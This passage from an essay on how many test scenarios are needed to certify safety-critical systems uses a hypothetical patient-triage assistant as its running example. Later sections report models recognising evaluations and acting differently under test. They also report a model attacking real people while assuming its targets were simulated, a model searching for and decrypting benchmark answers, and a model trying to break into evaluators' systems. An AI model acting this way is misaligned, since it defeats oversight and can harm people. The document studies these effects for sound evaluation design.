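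Hauer and colleagues assume that the observations are independent, and they admit that the probability of the hypothetical type is difficult to choose. More data also helps only if it is collected where the missing scenarios occur. For example, they write that continuing to collect data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains.

A list may also lack many types that are individually very rare but together make up a substantial share of use. The Good-Turing estimator, whose accuracy *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyses, gives that share from the number of types seen exactly once:

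share of unseen types ≈ types seen once / number of observations

Suppose the assistant's developer sorts 1,000 logged urgent conversations into types, and 80 of them are the only example of their type. The estimated share of future urgent conversations that will be of types not yet in the log is then 80/1,000, or about 8%, because if someone took one conversation out of the log at random, there would be an 8% chance that no other conversation of its type remained. At 20,000 urgent conversations a year, about 1,600 would be of unseen types, and the assistant would use up its allowance of 100 misses if it missed one in 16 of them.

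One example of a scenario type is hardly enough to test a system well on that type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to types with fewer examples than a chosen minimum, which helps a developer see more fully where evidence is limited.

### Stopping when new findings level off

Many testers stop when further tests reveal little new. Glasmacher and colleagues found that the number of different basic scenarios in their recordings levelled off, although some parameters needed more data than others. It is hard to convert this levelling off into a percentage of coverage, because nobody knows the total that the number is approaching. De Gelder and colleagues make this objection to counting distinct sequences of manoeuvres in their 2025 review.

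*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for simulators in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the vehicle under test. Testing may stop when recent runs have added almost no coverage and almost no new kinds of failure, and when the uncertainty interval around the failure rate is narrow enough. The share of faulty simulations must also be low, and every required type of scenario must have been tested. The testers set the thresholds themselves.

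In one demonstration, a version of the rule that used coverage, new kinds of failure and faulty simulations ended testing after 66 runs. That is far too few to establish a low failure rate, since even 66 randomly drawn scenarios with no failures would rule out only rates above about 4.4%. Cui and colleagues say their evidence does not set a universal number of runs or establish that a system is safe enough.

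Their experiments also show why testers have to check that the events they count are valid. Of 1,219 apparently dangerous events from one traffic simulator, 690 were artefacts of the simulation. When the researchers selected 100 events purely to maximise coverage, 58 were artefacts or otherwise invalid. Similarly, a simulated patient might describe symptoms clearly after testers had asked for a vague description, and that conversation shouldn't count towards the coverage of vague patients.

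It can also be unclear whether a failure is new. In an audit of 141 events, labels matched exactly in only 41% of cases, and the mismatches came mainly from disagreements over duplicates. If one reviewer treats two missed heart attacks as the same failure and another treats them as different, they may stop testing at different times.

A run of scenarios that reveals nothing new is weak evidence of good coverage. If 100 random scenarios reveal nothing new, there may still be a 3% chance that the next one will, by the same formula that applies to failures. The evidence is even weaker if testers keep going until they get such a run, just as it is when they extend a fixed test after a failure.

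### From coverage to a failure rate

The main objection to the coverage argument is that even full coverage does not provide a failure rate. Suppose the assistant passes one scenario for each of 100 types. If the types are equally common and testers picked each scenario at random within its type, they can rule out a failure rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, just as they could with 100 random scenarios. If one type accounts for half of all urgent conversations, the same result is much weaker evidence. At the same confidence, one passed test is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% on that type, and so with an overall rate of up to 47.5%.

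Rueß and Burton consider it unclear how to measure what coverage contributes to confidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. This problem applies to coverage measures in general. The percentage of scenario types tested doesn't show how often each type occurs or how often the system fails on it.

Supporters of coverage could reply that developers can add this information with the weighted sum introduced earlier. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) does this for traffic by grouping driving situations into classes, estimating how probable each class of hazardous situation is, and using the results to decide where more testing is needed.

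The reply succeeds, but at a price. Developers still need enough tests within each type to estimate its failure rate, so the division into types does not replace statistical testing. They also need reliable frequencies, and the 2025 review finds that research on scenario metrics has seldom discussed how uncertain those are. Finally, the sum needs a term for the types that nobody has seen:

θ ≤ p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ + u

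Here u is the share of use that falls outside the known types, and the formula assumes the worst case, in which the system always fails there. If u is 8%, as in the Good-Turing example, then even if an assistant handles every known type perfectly, testing can show only that it misses no more than 8% of emergencies, which is 16 times the limit.

Weighting coverage by frequency shows the size of this remainder. Weissensteiner and Stettinger suggest 99.73% as a possible threshold, because this is the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of the mean. For the assistant, this threshold would leave 0.27% of urgent conversations uncovered, or 54 a year. If the assistant missed them all, it would use up more than half of its allowance. The same threshold would be too low to be useful for an aircraft system that may fail only once in a billion flights.

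### Open-ended language

Engineers can define types of traffic scenario from lanes, vehicles and speeds, but Sifakis finds it difficult to imagine a coverage function for questions in natural language. He expects testers to rely on benchmarks written by experts, with people judging the answers.

Some kinds of text are easier to divide. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon and Chenouard (2026) measure how thoroughly tests exercise a written task description from which an AI model generates code. Using this measure to guide test creation uncovered over 30% more faults than using conventional code coverage. But a task description states what the program should do, which gives testers a list to check. A medical guideline on emergencies could serve the same purpose for the patient assistant, with at least one scenario for each instruction, but patients' own messages provide no such list.

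The Good-Turing estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts conversations into types, even when the assistant and its patients stay the same. If the developer sorts the 1,000 logged conversations by illness alone, and only five are the sole example of their type, the estimated share of unseen types is 0.5%. Sorting the same conversations by both illness and manner of description might produce the 80 single examples used above, and an estimate of 8%. If every distinct wording counts as a type, almost every conversation is unique and the estimate approaches 100%.

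Software can group the conversations automatically, but the grouping is still arbitrary. Hauer and colleagues warn that the number of groups depends on how the software measures similarity, and that certification authorities may find the groups hard to interpret.

Coverage is therefore most useful for the parts of a conversation that medicine already classifies, such as illnesses, age groups and warning signs. Doctors can agree on a list of these before testing begins, and a regulator can check whether different doctors sort the same conversations in the same way. There is no comparable list of the ways a frightened person might describe chest pain. Testers need a sample of real patient messages to find out how well the assistant handles such descriptions.

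## How to choose the scenarios

Testers can collect patient messages, or any other scenarios, in five main ways. Their choice determines what a regulator may conclude from the results.

| How testers choose | What the results can support | What testers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the operational profile | A failure rate in real use | How to draw from real use, or from a faithful model of it |
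| Stratified draws (a set number from each group) | A failure rate for each group and, after weighting, for all use | Each group's share of real use |
| Importance sampling (risky cases drawn more often, then weighted down) | A failure rate, often from far fewer scenarios | How probable each scenario is in use and in the test |
| Adversarial search (a person or program hunts for failures) | Proof that particular failures exist | Whether the failures could happen in real use |
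| Expert choice | Evidence about situations that experts consider important | What correct behaviour looks like |

Most bespoke scenarios are of the last kind. A doctor might write a case about a heart attack that feels like indigestion because she once saw a colleague miss one. If the patient assistant misses it too, the fault is real, regardless of how she chose the case. But passing 500 such cases doesn't show how often the assistant will fail in use, because nobody knows what share of real conversations they represent. Expert cases measure what Betschinske and colleagues call microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario, rather than macroscopic risk, the average risk to society.

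Experts can weight their cases, for example by estimating that heart attacks make up 8% of urgent conversations. Weighting doesn't remove all the bias, because a doctor still chose the heart attack cases by hand. The weighted result will overstate the failure rate if she chose the most confusing cases and understate it if she chose textbook ones. A better method is for experts to define the groups and write a template for each. A program then fills in the details at random, according to how often they occur, which makes the cases a stratified sample.

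### Testing only urgent conversations

Random draws from all conversations require the fewest assumptions, but 98% of the patient assistant's conversations cannot contain a missed emergency. Testers can instead apply the zero-failure formula to urgent conversations alone, where the limit is one miss in 200:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.005) = 597.6

Passing 598 urgent scenarios without a failure is therefore about as strong evidence as passing 29,956 general ones, which would include about as many emergencies.

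The saving depends on emergencies making up 2% of conversations. If they make up 4%, the same clean test rules out only rates above two misses per 10,000 conversations, twice the tolerance, and testers would need 1,197 urgent scenarios to restore the original bound. Testers can estimate the share from a log of conversations. If doctors read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find 200 emergencies, the true share probably lies between 1.7% and 2.3%, and a cautious regulator could plan for 2.3% by asking for about 690 urgent scenarios. The doctors have to sort the conversations themselves, because if the developer uses the assistant to pick out the urgent ones, the emergencies it misses will never enter the sample.

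598 is also a minimum, because it allows no failures. Such a test usually rejects even an assistant twice as good as required. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for a test that limits both the chance of passing an assistant that should fail and the chance of failing one that should pass. If an assistant at the limit should have a 5% chance of passing and one twice as good an 80% chance, the formula gives about 4,000 urgent scenarios, of which the assistant may fail roughly a dozen.

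### Separate claims for groups of patients

A system can meet a safety requirement on average and still fail it for some groups of people. In an example from Wiesbrock, a train's detection system is allowed to overlook a person on the track in at most one in 100 million cases. It overlooks people with light skin in one in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin in one in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average just about meets the requirement, even though the system overlooks people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock concludes that the requirement has to hold for each group separately.

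If the regulator wants the limit of one in 200 to hold for each of ten patient groups, such as children, pregnant women and people over 80, testers need 598 urgent scenarios per group, or 5,980 in total. Random sampling would be an inefficient way to get them, because a group that accounts for 1% of emergencies would contribute only about six scenarios to a random sample of 598.

If testers have 95% confidence in each of ten claims, their confidence that all ten hold is lower. If the assistant were at the limit in all ten groups, each group would have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and at least one would pass 40% of the time. Testers can get 95% confidence in all ten claims together by raising the confidence for each group to 99.5%, which takes 1,058 scenarios per group, or about 10,600 in total. The stricter test makes sense if the developer may sell the assistant to whichever groups pass.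 If the regulator will approve it only when all ten groups pass, 5,980 scenarios in total are enough, because any group over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

### Combining the groups

Testers combine the group results into an overall rate using the weighted sum introduced earlier. Wiesbrock notes that developers can salvage old test results in the same way if they have some tests in every group, but they then have to recalculate the confidence level.

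How to divide scenarios among groups depends on whether testers expect failures. In the earlier example, a quarter of urgent patients describe their symptoms vaguely, and the assistant misses 2% of their emergencies but only 0.2% of the others. Testing equal numbers of vague and clear descriptions would measure the overall failure rate as precisely as random draws do, with about 27% fewer scenarios, because more of the tests would use vague descriptions, where failures are more common. But equal numbers are a poor choice for a test that allows no failures. If the assistant passed 299 scenarios of each kind, testers could rule out only overall failure rates above one in 134, compared with one in 200 if it passed 598 random draws. The equal split does worse here because clear descriptions make up three-quarters of use but get only half of the tests.

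All of this requires knowing how common each group is, but real use has too many combinations of features to count. Wiesbrock proposes a "probabilistically extended ontology", a structured description of everything that can occur in the operational design domain, with probabilities attached. The modeler states how often each feature occurs on its own and how features influence one another, for example that cold weather is more common in winter. Algorithms then calculate the probabilities of combinations, and testers can sample scenarios from the result. He demonstrates this by modeling the surroundings of an automatic train.

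Ideally, the modeller keeps subdividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within each one. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that any approximation of real use is better than none. For the patient assistant, hospital records could show how common different ages and illnesses are, but not how common different ways of wording a message are.

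### Importance sampling

Testers who know roughly where a system fails can draw those situations more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails the scenario and 0 if it passes. The estimated failure rate is:

θ ≈ [w(x₁)f(x₁) + w(x₂)f(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)f(xₙ)] / n, where w(x) = P(x)/q(x)

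Each failure therefore counts in proportion to how much more, or less, common the scenario is in use than in the test.

Suppose tears in the aorta, the body's main artery, make up 0.5% of the assistant's urgent conversations, and testers raise them to 10% of a 1,000-scenario test. Each tear has a weight of 0.005/0.1 = 0.05, and each other emergency has a weight of 0.995/0.9 = 1.106. If the assistant misses 20 of the 100 tears and two of the 900 other emergencies, its estimated failure rate is (20 × 0.05 + 2 × 1.106)/1,000, or 0.32%. That is within the limit of 0.5%, although the assistant failed 2.2% of the test scenarios.

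The estimate is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If tears actually make up 2% of urgent conversations, the same 22 failures imply a rate of 0.62%, and the assistant should not pass. The test results would not reveal the mistake, and running more scenarios with the same weights would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

A second problem arises when testers guess wrongly where the failures are. Perhaps 1% of urgent patients joke about their symptoms, but the test includes such a patient only once in 10,000 draws. A test of 1,000 scenarios then has a 90% chance of including none, and the estimate would omit their emergencies. If one does appear and the assistant misses the emergency, that failure has a weight of 100 and adds ten percentage points to the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns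 that it can make the estimate collapse even when the test produces many other kinds of failure.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use a standard safeguard of drawing part of the test from the ordinary profile. If that part is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. They tested three small language models on school mathematics problems in which a program varied the names and numbers. After each round, the program shifted its choices towards the values that had caused failures. Failures clustered around certain values, and in one problem 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

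At best, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform random sampling. This was with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, when the researchers took the majority of 16 answers. With the majority of four, the reduction on the same problem almost disappeared. On another problem, where the model failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were more scattered, there was practically no reduction even with 16 answers. A patient usually gets one answer, so the smaller reductions may be closer to what the method would achieve with the assistant. Kim and colleagues also knew P(x) exactly, because they made every combination of values equally likely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) lists the need for exact input probabilities as a drawback of importance sampling over a model's inputs, and nobody knows the exact probability of a frightened patient's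 message.

### The Michigan vehicle tests

A group led by the University of Michigan has applied both hand-picked scenarios and importance sampling to the same open-source driving software, Autoware.Universe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

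The first test resembles a driving exam with 14 skills. For one skill, responding to a car that cuts in, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic. They ranked the possible situations by how hard the vehicle would have to brake, left out the trivial and impossible ones, and sampled the riskiest most densely. Across all skills they ran 783 cases three times each, and a single collision meant failing the skill. The software passed six of the 14 skills. Among the other eight, the collision rate ranged from 2.6% for left turns across oncoming traffic to 79% for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

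The researchers chose the cases for coverage and difficulty, not by how often they occur, so these percentages are not crash rates for real driving. The group attaches a confidence level to each skill, with a target of 95%, but only by assuming that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The software avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in cases. Without that assumption, passing 36 randomly drawn cases would rule out only collision rates above 8% with 95% confidence. Sifakis describes simulations in which vehicles handled a complex intersection but failed a simpler version of it, which is a reason to be wary of the assumption.

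For the second test, the group simulated a road network with random traffic. Simulated drivers occasionally overlooked a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crashes resembled local records. The simulated human traffic then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. To speed up the test, a program repeatedly picked the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and made its dangerous manoeuvres more probable. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each run by the normal probability of the traffic's behaviour at each moment divided by its altered probability, multiplied together over all moments.

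In about 3,500 laps over around 936 hours, the software had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Ordinary simulation would also have exposed the weakness of a system that crashes every 330 miles. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method works for a vehicle close to the human rate of one crash in 330,000 miles, where regulators would need it most.

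The random traffic also exposed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. In a small roundabout, the software froze if another car entered at a particular position relative to it, and its developers fixed this after the group reported it. At an intersection, the software stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light to yield to a car facing a red light, because its prediction module did not account for traffic lights.

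The estimated crash rate leaves out crashes caused by misreading camera images, because the researchers gave the software the exact positions of surrounding objects. The weights depend on the model of human drivers. If real drivers make some dangerous manoeuvre twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be about half the true rate.

### How much the hard cases matter

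Researchers disagree about whether testers should concentrate on hard cases. Random testing may never reach these cases, but many of the faults found by targeting them hardly ever cause harm, like the faults in Adams's study that each appeared about once in 5,000 years of operation. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that a test made up of extreme cases would miss the circumstances of most crashes, although it does not show that ordinary conditions are riskier per mile, since most driving takes place in them.

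Zhao and colleagues compare targeted and random testing by the failure rate that remains after developers have repaired whatever the tests found. If a system has one fault, which causes failures at rate q, then after t random scenarios the expected remaining rate is:

q(1 − q)ᵗ

In the formula for targeted testing, the chance that a targeted scenario exposes the fault replaces q inside the brackets. When that chance is the same everywhere, targeted testing is better only if the chance exceeds q. When the fault lies in a single type of scenario and testers divide their effort equally among n types, targeted testing is better if the faulty type makes up much less than 1/n of real use, and random testing is better if it makes up much more.

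The patient assistant shows how unequal the stakes are. Suppose a fault makes it miss one in ten emergencies of a single type, and testers can run 600 urgent scenarios. They can either draw the scenarios at random or write six for each of 100 types.

| Expected misses a year from the fault | Faulty type is 0.1% of emergencies | Faulty type is 10% of emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 2 | 200 |
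| After random testing and repair | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| After targeted testing and repair | 1.1 | 106 |

Targeted testing finds the rare fault more often than random testing does, but this prevents less than one missed emergency a year. On the common fault, targeted testing leaves the assistant over its limit of 100 misses, while random testing almost always finds the problem. These figures are based on Zhao and colleagues' assumption that every repair is perfect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

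The choice of scenarios depends on the number of users and the severity of the harm. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine appears about once a year across 5,000 machines. A fault also matters more if it can kill hundreds of people at once than if it delays one patient's treatment. Regulators can reasonably ask for random or weighted draws to measure the failure rate, as well as a targeted search for rare but catastrophic failures. They should keep the two sets of results separate, since adding 500 hand-picked failures to a random sample would inflate the estimated failure rate.

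### Forecasting rare failures of language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. A model's answer to the same question varies, so each question has its own probability of producing a bad answer. The researchers measure this probability for a sample of questions and take the ten highest values. On a suitable logarithmic scale, these values tend to rise in a straight line as the number of questions grows, so the researchers extend the line to estimate the highest probabilities among a much larger number of questions.

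From 900 questions, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000 questions. In tests of whether models would give dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a problem before release, but not to decide whether an assistant meets a limit. With that margin of error, a forecast of one miss in 1,000 could mean a true rate anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a range that includes the limit of one in 200.

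Other methods reduce the computation needed to measure the probability for a single question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that one answer per question is too few. When the researchers took one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them, but when they took 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. To avoid so many runs, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common and then weighted the results, as in importance sampling. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and repeatedly shifts computation towards unfinished answers that seem likely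 to end in failure.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study failures that safety training has made rare. They reverse the effect of the training until the failure is common, measure its rate there, and extrapolate back to the trained model. With up to about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Weighting the answers instead of extrapolating was more accurate when the failure took only one form, but was sometimes far off when it took several, because the altered model did not always reproduce them all. Their method requires the complete word-by-word probabilities of the model before and after training, which a developer has but an outside tester who sees only the answers does not.

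Cheaper runs do not reduce the number of different scenarios a regulator needs. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one message is of little use in predicting the probability for the next patient's message. Their results and those of Jones and colleagues apply to new questions only if those questions resemble the ones in the sample. Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and real ones come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that people may adapt their questions to the model or start using it in new settings.

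## Whether a test result holds in use

The 598 urgent scenarios are enough only if the grader scores every answer correctly, the patient assistant treats test patients the same way as real ones, and patients use the version that passed. If any of these conditions fails, running more scenarios usually just makes a misleading figure more precise. If the grader overlooks a known share of failures, however, testers can compensate by running more scenarios.

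### Errors in grading

Suppose the grader catches a share s of the emergencies that the assistant misses. An assistant at the limit of one miss in 200 then appears to fail at a rate of only 0.005s, so the number of clean scenarios has to satisfy:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.005s)

The requirement rises from 598 scenarios to 665 if the grader catches 90% of misses, and to 1,197 if the grader catches half.

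Testers can estimate s, the share of wrong answers the grader catches, by mixing in answers they know are wrong. If the grader catches 90 out of 100, the true share could be as low as about 84%, so a cautious regulator would ask for about 710 scenarios. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the assistant's own.

The formula assumes that the grader is equally likely to overlook any miss. If the grader and the assistant both mistake pressure under the breastbone for indigestion, the grader will pass every such miss, however many scenarios the testers run. The danger is greatest when the same language model is both assistant and grader.

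False alarms hurt the developer. If a grader wrongly fails one correct answer in 1,000, a perfect assistant has a 45% chance of failing the 598-scenario test. Doctors can fix this by rereading every answer the grader rejects, which means only about six answers even if the grader wrongly fails one in 100. But this check can only lower the number of failures, because any misses the grader overlooked are among the answers it passed. Finding those is slow because they are rare. If the assistant is at the limit and the grader catches 90% of misses, only about one answer in 2,000 is an overlooked miss.

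### How far graders agree

Doctors often disagree about whether an answer to a patient is good enough. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), two physicians independently judged whether an AI model's answers met specific written criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements. Their kappa was 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

AI graders sometimes agree with human graders almost as often as humans agree with each other. In *DischargeSim* (2025), two clinicians compared pairs of simulated conversations with patients leaving hospital. The clinicians agreed with each other 85.7% of the time, and an AI grader agreed with them 79.6% of the time. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) found 95.4% agreement between an AI grader and trained annotators on 3,864 items, though all the answers came from one model. In *Evaluating Multimodal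 LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of AI models matched the main expert panels more closely than a second human panel did, although that panel scored only 30 cases.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of real cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. It also cites a comparison of five AI graders in which even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Using several graders may not help. When *DischargeBench* (2026) added two leading models to its AI grader, agreement with physicians did not rise.

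How well graders agree depends largely on what they have to judge. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), a small study of practice consultations for medical students, human graders hardly agreed on whether the language was natural or fluent. An AI grader and the humans agreed well on a checklist, except when the consultation involved analysing documents. *MATRI* (2026), which evaluates an assistant for maternal health, likewise found almost no agreement on communication between its AI grader and experts. Its developers use the AI grader to compare versions and leave the final assessment of safety-critical behaviour to clinicians. A regulator of the patient assistant would do best to ask the graders a narrow question, such as whether the assistant told the patient to get emergency help at once.

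Even a narrow criterion can be wrong for the place where people will use the system. Hisada and colleagues adapted an international set of criteria to Japan, where, for example, the number for an ambulance is 119. For the criteria that deduct points for errors, adapting them rather than just translating them reduced false penalties by 7.1 percentage points. The translated criteria still ranked 18 models in roughly the same order, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have missed the problem.

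None of these agreement figures can substitute for s. If an assistant handles 99.5% of emergencies correctly, a grader who passes every answer is right 99.5% of the time but catches none of the failures. Regulators need separate figures for how many known failures the grader catches and how many correct answers it rejects.

### Simulated patients and traffic

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared AI models with people trained to play patients with respiratory problems, and found that the models reproduced the clinical content fairly well but differed in style and emotional expression. Human actors are an imperfect standard, however. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) notes that people acting out medical scenarios online have less at stake than real patients, so their emotional reactions may be weaker.

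Some developers report more lifelike behaviour. The AI patients in *MedPI* (2026) showed confusion when doctors used unexplained medical terms, and timed their disclosures according to how trustworthy the doctor seemed. These observations come from within the simulation and were not compared with real patients. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compares simulated patients with depression against human dialogue.

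How patients communicate can change the result considerably. In *VeriSim* (2026), a stress test of medical AI with patients who communicate poorly, one medical model, Meditron-70B, scored 15.6 points lower. Simulated patients may also be too cooperative. Suppose the patient assistant asks three questions before giving advice, and one in 100 real urgent patients stops replying before the third. The assistant would miss at least 1% of emergencies, twice the limit, but a test with simulated patients who always reply would not reveal this.

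Traffic simulations have similar gaps, such as the misread camera images that the Michigan tests left out.

Zhao and colleagues propose a way to measure whether a simulation estimates risk faithfully. Let θₛ be the failure rate estimated in simulation and θᵣ the rate estimated in real use. The simulator has sufficient "risk estimation fidelity" if the two are likely to be close:

P(|θₛ − θᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

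Here ε is the largest acceptable difference, and 1 − α is the required confidence. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With ε set at two percentage points, the probability is about 83%, short of the required 95%. Running 4,000 simulated scenarios raises it only to 91%, because more runs reduce random error but leave the simulator's bias unchanged. After the engineers improve the simulator, 2,000 new runs produce 58 near misses (2.9%), and the simulator narrowly passes.

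The engineers then run 50,000 scenarios and estimate a rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. That narrow range applies only to the simulator. The road tests gave 3.4%, and the tolerance of two percentage points still applies. Zhao and colleagues say that engineers need further evidence of the simulator's accuracy, such as the quality of its physical models, before they use the simulated result to assess the vehicle. They also warn that the two rates can agree even if the vehicle fails in different ways in the simulator and on the road.

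For rare failures, the method needs more real data than a regulator is likely to have before approval. Suppose the patient assistant misses one emergency in 200 and the regulator wants the two estimates to agree within 0.1 percentage points. Even with a perfect simulator and unlimited simulated runs, this would take about 19,000 real urgent conversations, almost a year's worth. Zhao and colleagues point out that a much smaller real sample will usually contain no failures, and that the check may then approve a simulator that is wrong in the same direction as the sample.

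### Whether models recognise tests

A language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, examines models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Chinese news coverage of the findings, reports that in one test a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

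The 96% covers every case in which the model raised the possibility, whether or not it then acted differently. It also comes from an alignment test, and a message about chest pain looks more like ordinary use. The figure therefore can't be applied to a medical or banking test.

Models can nevertheless recognise many ordinary tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. Given one of each at random, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Models may recognise fewer tests when they aren't asked to. The real conversations came from public collections, so the models might find it harder to tell test messages from a health service's own records.

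Some of a model's ability to recognize tests may have little to do with understanding the situation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites evidence that common methods for detecting test awareness inside models mainly track the prompt's format. Testers can remove these formatting clues by giving test messages the spelling mistakes, length and layout of real ones. They should also choose believable tasks, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was.

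Reading a model's answers is not a reliable way to tell whether it recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose internal workings can be inspected. Activity inside every model distinguished tests from real conversations, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it had noticed.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested, and the models' behaviour on safety tasks changed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of this effect varied between models. It also cites a study in which adding or removing stated awareness of being tested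 had at most small effects on open models' answers. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link stated awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

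Most of this research concerns matters such as refusing harmful requests, so it does not show whether a model misses fewer heart attacks when a scenario looks like a test. If testers knew that the patient assistant missed emergencies twice as often in real use as in tests, they could allow for it by requiring 1,197 scenarios without a miss instead of 598. They could look for such a gap by comparing its results on obvious and disguised tests. But for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one miss in 400 to one in 200, they would need about 9,400 scenarios of each kind, far more than the approval test requires.

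A missed emergency should count as a failure whatever the assistant believed about the patient, even if the developer argues that it knew the patient was fictional. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. In replications, the model frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

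### Leaked scenarios

Suppliers train language models on large amounts of published text, so a published scenario may end up in the training data along with its correct answer. Suppose 200 of the 598 urgent scenarios have leaked and the assistant has learned the answers. The other 398 rule out only miss rates above one in 133. Testers can replace the leaked scenarios if they know which ones they are, but otherwise they can't safely rely on any particular part of the set.

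A model with internet access can also look for answers during the test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, another LessWrong post, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers to a web-browsing benchmark online and to decrypt the test data. AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration error made impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the test less realistic if the assistant will search the web in use.

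The usual protection is a held-out set of scenarios, which testers keep secret from the developer. The set is hard to keep secret after the first test. If the assistant runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every test message and could later train on it. Changing the names and ages in old scenarios makes memorised answers less useful, but the new versions are not independent draws.

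A developer can also keep trying even when the test sets are secret. An assistant at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one test. If a developer submits 14 different versions, all at the limit, and each is tested on a new secret set, there is a 51% chance that at least one will pass. A regulator therefore needs to know about the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

### Changes after approval

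Zhao and colleagues list software updates among the reasons a failure rate may change. A developer can reduce this problem by version pinning, which means the product keeps using one exact version of the underlying model. For the patient assistant, the developer would also have to freeze the instructions given to the model, any medical documents it uses and any filters on its answers, because a change to any of these can change the advice.

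Pinning can reduce safety, because a pinned assistant keeps its known faults and may give outdated advice when medical guidelines change. Pinning also depends on the supplier, who may withdraw the old version. It doesn't prevent changes in real use, such as those an epidemic would bring.

The alternative is to retest the system after each change, which requires a new set of scenarios each time. For some medical devices, the FDA can approve a plan for changes in advance.

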